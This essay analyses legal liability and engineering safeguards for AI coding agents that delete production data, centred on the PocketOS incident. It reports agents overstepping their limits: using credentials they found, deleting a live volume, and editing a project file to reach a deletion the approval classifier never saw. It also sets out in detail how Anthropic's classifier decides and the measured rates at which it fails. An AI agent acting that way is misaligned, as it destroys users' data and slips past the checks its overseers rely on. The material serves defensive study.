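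Blame can also move from people to machines. In *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone* (2020), Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung studied text conversations in which an AI system suggested replies. When a conversation went badly, people assigned the AI some of the responsibility they would otherwise have assigned to their human partner. An operator who publishes an agent's confession may benefit from the same effect, whether or not they intend to.

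### What an operator could foresee

Most legal systems deal with careless harm through the law of negligence. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *AB 316* (2025), a plaintiff must prove that the defendant had a duty to take care and breached it, and that the breach was the legal cause of the injury. Conduct breaches the duty if it creates an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm.

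The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea of unreasonable risk as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Courts don't apply the formula mechanically, but it shows how publicity changes what they can expect of people.

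Suppose, with invented figures, that replacing a broad token with a narrower one costs a company $500 in staff time, and that losing its database would cost $200,000. The replacement is worthwhile if the yearly chance of the loss is above 500 / 200,000, or 1 in 400. A manager who has never heard of an agent deleting a database might reasonably put the chance at 1 in 1,000:

- Before the incidents are known: 1/1,000 × $200,000 = $200, less than the precaution costs
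- Afterwards, at an estimate of 1 in 100: 1/100 × $200,000 = $2,000, four times what it costs

After the reports about Replit, Kiro and PocketOS, a company can hardly claim that it had no reason to consider that an agent might cause damage, even if its agent is no more dangerous than before. But the reports don't show how likely such damage is, and a court that assigned it a high probability after seeing the damage would be judging with hindsight.

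Developers knew about the risk of destructive actions before their customers did, and they know more about it. OpenAI has tested its models for such actions since at least November 2025. With enough users, a developer that has these measurements can be nearly certain that some customers will lose data, though it can't predict which ones. This weakens Matthias's argument as it applies to developers. Customers know much less about the model, but they can find out where their own production credentials are. Developers usually can't, so each party can prevent some damage that the other can't.

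Publicity about earlier incidents makes the harm more foreseeable for a developer, but it also lets the developer argue that a customer who gave an agent broad access in late 2026 knew the danger.

### California's limit on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" a plaintiff alleges. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

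Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of any other person or company. These exceptions were not in the version of the bill that the committees analyzed. TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that the bill might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even if it was relevant to those three matters. A later analysis for the California Legislature lists the exceptions among the Senate's amendments.

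Before the amendments, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a prediction that defendants would claim their AI "acted unforeseeably" and that the bill would prevent this. The final text bars defendants from arguing that they aren't liable because the agent acted by itself, but it apparently lets them use the same log to argue that no reasonable person could have foreseen the deletion. Courts will have to distinguish between the two arguments.

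Under AB 316, plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) notes, so no one is automatically liable. A developer can also still argue "user error" and point to the customer's fault. If a customer sues over a loss of $100,000 and the court finds the customer 40 percent at fault, the customer can recover at most $60,000.

The defense that AB 316 prohibits may never have worked. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had used it successfully, although the law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers had tried. Both committees cite a Canadian case against a company that used AI. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline then refused the discount, arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". A tribunal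 in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, finding it responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, called the principal. What an agent does within its authority generally binds the principal. Employers also answer for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, often even if the employee broke an instruction while trying to do the job.

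An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, because it is not a legal person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, if an engineer uses Kiro and it deletes a customer's data, the deletion is the engineer's act, much as if the engineer had typed the command.

Treating the AI as an employee would usually lead to the same result for outsiders. An agent that overreaches is still working on the task it was given, so its user, as the employer, would have to compensate anyone it harmed. The comparison doesn't hold inside the company. An employer can discipline or retrain a careless employee, whose professional reputation is also at stake. The user of an AI agent can only stop using it, adjust its setup, or try to recover the loss from its supplier.

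Moffatt's case supports making a company answer to outsiders for its AI, but it doesn't help decide how much the company can then recover from its supplier either.

### The European Union's rules on defective products

A person harmed by a defective product in the European Union doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853; European Parliament and Council, 2024) explicitly extends this no-fault liability to software, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

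A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The directive's preamble comes close to answering Matthias by stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for harm from that behavior. A warning alone does not make a dangerous product safe, and foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as misuse caused by lapses of concentration. A company that sells an agent could therefore struggle to rely on a warning that users must check every command.

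The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove a defect. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include an agent's transcript or the results of safety tests. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

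Several companies can be liable for the damage one agent causes. If a coding tool contains another company's model, the model may count as a component, and the claimant can seek full compensation from either manufacturer. The component's manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. The model's manufacturer would therefore have a defense if it could prove that the harness's design caused the defect, and replaying the session with several models could provide evidence.

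Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. Several developers and researchers have published tests of destructive behavior, so this defense will probably be hard to use for agents that delete data.

This helps only some victims, because only natural persons (human beings, not companies) can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. The table applies only if the claimant has already proved that a defective agent caused the loss.

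| Loss | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|
| Family photos on a home computer, with no backup | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
| The same photos, restored from a backup at no cost | Usually none for material loss |
| A photo collection from which the owner also sells prints | No, because the data have a professional use |
| A laptop used for both work and family, damaged beyond repair | Yes, because mixed use does not exclude property |
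| A car rental firm's bookings | No, because a company can't claim and the data are professional |
| A traveler's extra costs after a booking disappears | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The third and fourth rows are easy to confuse. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes the directive as covering data "not used exclusively for professional purposes", but that is the rule for property. The directive excludes data with any professional use, according to the preamble to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. But in most of the well-known incidents, agents deleted professional data.

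The new rules will also take effect unevenly. A directive generally works between private parties only through national laws, and Eversheds Sutherland reported on November 3, 2026 that only Hungary and Croatia had finished passing theirs. Twelve countries had started, and the other 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Agents on sale before the deadline stay under the old rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a later modification can bring an older product under the new ones. The modification must be substantial, so a routine update would not be enough, but replacing an agent's model with one that creates new dangers might be.

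A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier to prove fault in claims under national law, including claims by companies. The European Commission withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). The July 2026 laboratory incidents revived the argument over liability, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a debate about who should answer for harm during testing. Directive 2024/2853 mostly does not cover such harm, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

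Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament debated the matter in late October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member, called the withdrawal a big mistake, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak asked for a liability law that also covers development and testing. Arba Kokalari, of the center-right, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But that act mainly covers how companies should prevent harm, and a company that has lost its database still needs a basis for claiming compensation.

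### Contracts between companies

When an agent destroys a company's data, the contract with the supplier often matters more than any of these rules. Software suppliers commonly promise little about how well a product works and limit what they will pay if it fails. Suppose a customer pays $40 a month for a coding agent and the contract limits compensation to one year's fees. If the agent causes a $200,000 loss, the customer can recover at most $480 under the contract.

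Directive 2024/2853 prohibits limits on liability, but only for the people and losses it covers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the client. The directive would not change this because it does not cover lost money.

A customer can try to avoid the limit by suing for negligence instead. But many American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, especially between companies that have a contract. They have also disagreed about whether lost data counts as damaged property. Courts may also refuse to enforce a limit in extreme cases, such as fraud or deliberate harm. A supplier that hid what it knew about an agent would be more likely to lose the limit's protection this way than one that published it.

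No court appears to have ruled on an AI agent's deletion of a company's data. The closest precedent the California committees cite is Moffatt's case, which concerned a chatbot's bad advice and a small refund. The contracts may partly explain the lack of rulings, since few companies would sue for $480. Some disputes also probably end in private settlements.

### Dividing the duties at PocketOS

The PocketOS deletion involved four companies: PocketOS itself, Cursor, which makes the coding tool, Anthropic, which developed the model, and Railway, which provided the infrastructure. The analysis of their duties below is not a legal finding, and their contracts could change the result.

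The car rental firms that lost access to their bookings bought a service from PocketOS, and some may never have heard of the other three companies. They would therefore seek compensation from PocketOS first. PocketOS could not avoid responsibility by pointing out that an agent had acted without permission, but it could try to recover its costs from its suppliers.

| Company | What it could control | Facts that would add to its responsibility | Facts that would reduce it |
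|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Storage of the token, its own backups, the wording of the task | Someone had approved the deletion or switched off approval | No narrower token could have managed its domains |
| Cursor | Approval requests, standing instructions, limits on commands | The tool sent the deletion without asking, although its settings required approval | It clearly identified the production volume and someone accepted |
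| Anthropic | Training, testing, information for its customers | It knew that Opus 4.6 often used credentials it happened to find, and did not warn Cursor | Other models make the same deletion just as often in the same session |
| Railway | Types of token, the undo period, the way it presented backups | No available token could manage the domains without also being able to delete the volume | A suitable token was available and clearly explained |

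PocketOS's clearest failures have little to do with AI. It left a production token on a developer's computer, and without outside help it could restore only an old copy of its data. A thief or a careless employee could have done damage through the same weaknesses. Crane's best defense is that nobody at the company knew what the token could do, which is more convincing if Railway never explained the token's permissions when someone created it.

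The case against Railway rests largely on its dashboard, which gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion. This showed that the company could foresee accidental deletions and knew how to make them reversible. In Hand's terms, the burden of extending the delay to the API might have been small compared with the loss of a customer's database. Railway could answer that the request carried a valid token, and that customers who automate their systems may rely on deletions taking effect immediately. That would justify letting customers switch the delay off, but it would be a weak reason for having no delay by default.

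If California law applied, AB 316 would stop PocketOS, Cursor and Anthropic from arguing that the agent had acted autonomously, because PocketOS used the agent and the other two developed it or part of it. Railway apparently neither used nor developed the agent, so the law would probably not stop it from making that argument. Railway would still have to defend the way its own API handled the request.

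Cursor's responsibility depends mainly on what happened just before the agent sent the request. If the tool displayed a readable warning and a developer accepted it, much of the responsibility moves to PocketOS. If the tool showed only the volume's identifier and the developer approved the request after a long series of routine approvals, the developer looks more like Elish's crumple zone and responsibility moves back toward Cursor. If PocketOS had turned approvals off, it matters whether Cursor had explained the risk or had encouraged customers to turn them off.

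Anthropic's responsibility depends most directly on the agent's choice. The company's own log of misbehavior includes a similar case, in which an agent looked for other access tokens. A claimant would want to know when Anthropic first saw this behavior, how often Opus 4.6 showed it, and what Anthropic told companies that built products on the model. The case against Anthropic would be stronger if the task were replayed with other models and only Opus 4.6 deleted the volume. If changing Cursor's instructions stopped the deletion, that would point toward Cursor.

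Responsibility depends partly on where the agent got the volume's identifier, which the transcript could show. If the source labeled the volume as production, the case against the model and the coding tool would be stronger, but if the identifier came from a misleading PocketOS configuration file, PocketOS would bear more of the responsibility.

On the public evidence, PocketOS and Railway bear the most responsibility, because both have acknowledged weaknesses in what they controlled. That judgment may partly reflect which companies have published accounts. Most of the evidence about what Cursor and Anthropic contributed is in the session's records and the two companies' own tests, which a lawsuit could force them to disclose.

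## Choosing safeguards that fit the failure

Whoever pays for a lost database, the companies involved have to change something to prevent the next loss. A change that deals with one cause may do nothing about another. This table matches each diagnosis with its main remedy and with damage that remedy would not prevent.

| Diagnosis | Main remedy | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Technical fault | Repair the code and add a test for the fault | Correct software carries out a harmful command |
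| Misconfiguration | Least privilege | The agent misuses a permission that its task needs |
| Overreach | A check that the user authorized the act | The agent acts on an authorized request but picks the wrong target |
| Scope mistake | A check of the target before the command runs | The agent identifies the target correctly and deletes it anyway |

An undo function helps in all four cases because it works whatever caused the deletion. Incidents with several causes usually need several of these remedies.

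### Least privilege when the task includes deletion

Least privilege means giving a user or program only the permissions its task needs. This protection doesn't depend on anyone's judgment at the time, because the system blocks a forbidden command even if it seems sensible to the agent. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion.

Least privilege is harder to apply when the task requires deleting things. If a user asks an agent to remove old storage volumes, the agent needs permission to delete volumes, but permission to delete any volume would also let it delete the live one. The narrowest workable permission covers only specific volumes and expires when the task ends. Least privilege can therefore still work here, provided somebody can list the volumes beforehand.

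Often nobody can specify the old volumes in advance, because finding them is part of the agent's job. One solution is to have the agent first investigate with read-only access and list the old volumes. A person checks the list, and the system then grants permission for only those volumes. This takes longer, and any mistake the person misses will carry over into the permission.

Many teams rely on written instructions to cover what permissions can't. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that developers write in Claude Code's file of standing instructions with the controls the tool can enforce. Those controls could cover 31.5 percent of the written rules about destructive commands, according to an automated estimate, and checks by human annotators suggest that the method overestimates coverage. A permission rule can block a command or a file path but often can't express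 the whole condition. "Never commit secrets," for example, depends on what a file contains. A rule against deleting anything without a recent backup would have the same problem.

Two findings count against the claim that least privilege is enough. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that did more than they were asked while staying within their permissions, so the agents overreached even though the setup worked as intended. Kaya and colleagues found that agents using PostgreSQL destroyed as many original records with narrow access as with broad access.

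When an agent's permissions are too narrow, people switch the restrictions off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a Cursor user who disabled deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. Least privilege is still the right place to start, because the other safeguards don't have to cover permissions the agent doesn't have.

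### Checking the target

Scope mistakes call for a check on what the command will affect. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting an old branch or rolling back a release, and varied only the wording of the request. The requests ranged from the clearest, which named a unique target, to the vaguest, which used phrases such as "the old one" that fitted several targets.

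Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that did exactly what the user wanted fell from 67.9 percent when the request named the target to 8.6 percent with the vaguest wording. The share that acted on a wrong object rose from 9.6 to 75.1 percent. The agents ran without approval prompts in simulated systems, and several used small models, so the rates don't predict what happens in a company. But because the environment stayed the same, the missing name must have caused the difference. Naming the exact resource is also about the easiest precaution a user can take.

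Warnings about the stakes had almost no effect. The agents acted in 65.5 percent of runs when the request concerned a contained system and in 64.0 percent when it concerned a shared or production one. This suggests that a "production" label is a weak safeguard if the agent only has to read it. A stronger one would be a small program in the harness that looks up the resource's environment before a deletion and blocks the deletion if the user named a different one. At PocketOS, where the task was in staging, such a check would have stopped the request if Railway's records listed the volume under production. The check works only if the records are accurate and the user has named an environment.

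Ji and colleagues also recommend a harness with a built-in tool for asking the user questions, but their results on this are mixed. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs in the Codex harness and 10.5 percent in another harness, OpenCode, yet it acted on a wrong target slightly more often in Codex (24.3 percent against 20.3 percent). Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 acted on a wrong target slightly less often in the harness where it asked more. An agent that asks about the cases it finds doubtful can still guess wrong in the others.

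### Soft delete and staged changes

A soft delete is a deletion that someone can undo for a set period. When a user deletes a volume on Railway, the company waits 48 hours before erasing it, and the user can cancel the deletion during that time. When the agent deleted PocketOS's volume through the API, this delay applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Within days Railway extended it to the API so that "a runaway script or an overeager agent", in the words of Railway's *Changelog #0288*, could not erase data with a single request. According to Abdelwahab, the company also added a delay to the deletion of backups.

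The old behavior was not a technical fault. Customers' deployment scripts relied on it, as Abdelwahab explains, but it was dangerous with agents.

A soft delete has several limits:

- Somebody has to notice in time. If an agent deletes a volume on Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday, the 48 hours have passed. Among the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that show when users noticed the harm, 83 percent noticed at once, 10 percent later and 8 percent not at all.
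- It covers only certain commands. An agent that deletes rows inside a database never asks Railway to delete a volume, so the delay doesn't apply and recovery depends on backups.
- It can't reverse every consequence. Restoring a service does not give customers back the hours they spent without it, and nobody can recall a password that has leaked.

Staging holds changes for review before they take effect. On Railway, changes such as adding a service or removing a database collect in a list. The user can compare the proposed system with the current one and discard individual changes, and nothing happens until the user deploys the rest. The PocketOS agent bypassed this step by sending its request directly to the API. Staging works only if the agent has no other route to the live system and can't approve its own changes.

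*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a filesystem built on this principle. The agent works on a staged version of the files, and only the user can make the changes permanent. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other 3, it mistook the damage for part of the task, but the changes still needed the user's approval.

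### Peer review and approval fatigue

After the December outage, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access." A second engineer who knows what the first one wants and can see exactly what a command will affect could catch both overreach and scope mistakes, whether an agent or a person proposed the command. Amazon does not say whether the reviewer approves each change or only the access. If the reviewer approves only the access, an agent could issue dozens of commands that no reviewer has read.

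Reviewers also become less attentive as they approve many routine requests, a problem called approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates it with two imaginary safeguards for the same agent. Under the first, the agent needs approval five times, and the reviewer reads each request. Under the second, it needs approval hundreds of times, and the reviewer approves a malicious action out of habit. The second safeguard involves more oversight but has the worse outcome, so a company has to decide where to use its reviewers' limited attention.

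Code review provides some evidence of this. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents for public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last. Their comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of code quality, so they could not rule out that the agents had improved and their changes deserved more approvals and fewer comments.

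People seem to pay more attention to a few important questions than to many small ones. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of its individual permission requests. Not all of those rejections concern safety, since a user may prefer another approach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Both findings are reasons to have users review a list of proposed deletions rather than every command. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing in each prompt whether the user could recover from the action.

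Some users stop reviewing altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. If a safeguard asks for approval too often, users may turn it off.

### How Anthropic's approval classifier decides

Claude Code's auto mode hands most approvals to a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic tuned it mainly to catch overeager behavior and honest mistakes. A proposed action goes through these steps:

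1. The harness immediately allows actions that only read or search, along with anything the user has specifically permitted. It sets aside permissions so broad that they would let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because users can review those through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands.
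4. In the first stage, the classifier answers only whether to block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt.
5. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage examines the same material again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides.
6. If the second stage blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the user.

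Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It also withholds the results of commands because they may contain planted instructions. As a result, the classifier can't verify a target. If the user never mentioned a particular job number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a list or invented it. In a case like PocketOS, the classifier would not receive a list that labeled the volume as production. It might still block the deletion because the user had not named the volume, or block an earlier search for usable tokens.

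Adding the second stage reduces the number of ordinary actions wrongly blocked but lets more overeager ones through. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 percent, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4 percent. On 52 real overeager actions, the share that got through rose from 6.6 percent after the first stage to 17 percent after both.

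Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine cases, so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. In one case, it counted the instruction "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to a project) as permission for a forced push, which overwrites the project's history. In other cases, it counted the user's earlier approval of a similar action as permission.

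The user's request is evidence of their goal, and a forced push may well serve it, but the request doesn't show that they would accept losing the history. To judge that, the classifier would have to determine whether someone who knew what the command would destroy had agreed to it. The text contains the request but not the user's view of the loss, so the classifier can easily treat the request as agreement to the loss.

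Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A classifier given only the agent's commands, without the user's messages, shows why. It missed the fewest dangerous actions because it couldn't mistake a user's message for consent, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

### People and the classifier in Anthropic's August study

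Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode. The unofficial *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November, interactive sessions on every plan started in that mode. Anthropic supported the change with an experiment and an analysis of real sessions, both on its own product.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the experiment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did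 not change with session length.

The testers were not working on their own systems, so they may have been less careful than an engineer with a live database, but they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The decline over a session fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the timing of the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the hardest decisions for a classifier are about whether an ambiguous request authorizes an action.

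These doubts are unlikely to reverse the gap, because testers would have had to refuse more than six times as many commands to match the classifier. The study is good evidence that people who approve a stream of routine prompts miss most of the dangerous commands.

The second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. All came from accounts that allow this use of their data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for auto mode sessions was 2.4 percent.

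These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm in ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode, and engineers who work on production systems may prefer to approve commands themselves. Their sessions would then contain more serious harm even if manual approval were just as safe. The comparison therefore supports the experiment's result, but less strongly than its numbers suggest.

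Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production, even though people did so badly in the study. A person who reviews one important change, knowing what depends on it, is in a very different position from a tester who has clicked through 50 prompts. The study did not measure that kind of careful review.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post that takes its title from Anthropic's, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals but notes that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about planted instructions. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which is close to least privilege.

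### Harder tests of the classifier

Researchers outside Anthropic have found situations where the classifier does much worse. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to clean up files or branches, cancel jobs or restart services. Each request made the user's aim clear, but many left the exact targets or limits open. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions the agent attempted, or 81.0 percent. The researchers stress that this figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

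Some of the 115 actions never reached the classifier. When the usual command for deleting stored objects was missing, the agent edited the file that listed them, and auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project. Version control can restore such a file, but if a running system reads it first, the damage may already have happened. The classifier examined 91 of the unsafe actions and allowed 64 (70.3 percent). It also blocked 31.9 percent of the safe actions it examined, so stricter settings alone would not have solved the problem.

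Anthropic has since given the classifier more information. For example, the classifier now receives the current state of the project's files before a command runs that could discard unsaved work. In Apollo Research's tests with artificial attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after such changes.

A command's text may also not show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to delete old build files and rebuild a program. In one project, the instruction deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another, a line in a separate file makes the same instruction delete the source code. An approver that reads only the command can't tell which will happen.

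A system called Caper first runs each command in an isolated container without internet access. It records which files changed and what the command tried to contact, and another AI model compares this report with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the container to its earlier state and tells the agent why. In one test, a database migration also dropped three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command.

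On 102 tasks with damage hidden inside a tool, 62.7 percent ended in harm under Claude Code's own approval procedure, compared with 6.9 percent under Caper. The same OpenAI model made the decisions both times, so the difference came from the information it received. On a broader set of tasks the improvement was smaller, from 14.8 to 10.0 percent. Wu and colleagues built the hidden-damage test themselves, ran each task once, and did not include attackers who knew how Caper worked.

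Caper can only rehearse what happens inside the container. A request to delete a volume at Railway takes effect on Railway's servers, and restoring the container would not bring the volume back. Caper has to block the connection during the rehearsal, so its report would show an attempt to reach Railway but not what the request would destroy. The provider has to offer a way to undo such commands.

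### How the layers combine

Suppose an agent makes 10 destructive attempts. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, the expected number that get past each safeguard is:

- Human review: 10 × (1 − 0.136) = 8.6
- The classifier: 10 × (1 − 0.89) = 1.1

Now add an undo that recovers the data in 90 percent of cases. This rate is an assumption, not a measurement.

- Human review and undo: 8.6 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.86
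- The classifier and undo: 1.1 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.11

With these numbers, combining inattentive reviewers with a good undo results in slightly fewer permanent losses than using the classifier without an undo. The undo is worth having even for a company that trusts its classifier.

Ninety percent may be too optimistic. Among the reports with a known outcome in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 40 percent involved data that users could not fully recover. At that rate, the classifier and undo together would leave 1.1 × 0.40 = 0.44 permanent losses. A cloud service with soft delete should do better, because those reports mostly concern files on people's own computers and users are probably more likely to report a lasting loss than one they could reverse.

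Multiplying the rates also assumes that each layer works as well on cases an earlier layer missed as on all cases. Anthropic's numbers show that this can be wrong. The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers had caught 13.6 percent of those, about 100 would have passed both layers. They caught 6, about 5 percent, so 110 passed both. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognize too.

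The consequences can be much worse when one of the safeguards is an undo. A 90 percent recovery rate means that 1 of the 10 deletions cannot be reversed. If the classifier is as likely to catch that deletion as any other, the expected number of permanent losses is 0.11. If it always misses that deletion, the expected number is 1.0, about nine times as high, even though each safeguard's individual success rate is unchanged.

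One weakness can defeat two safeguards. At PocketOS, a direct API request bypassed both the staged review and the 48-hour delay, but Railway's copies at another site survived because the request did not reach them. A company can separate its own backups in the same way by keeping their credentials off every machine the agent uses. It should also practice restoring them, because backups can fail unnoticed, as GitLab's did.
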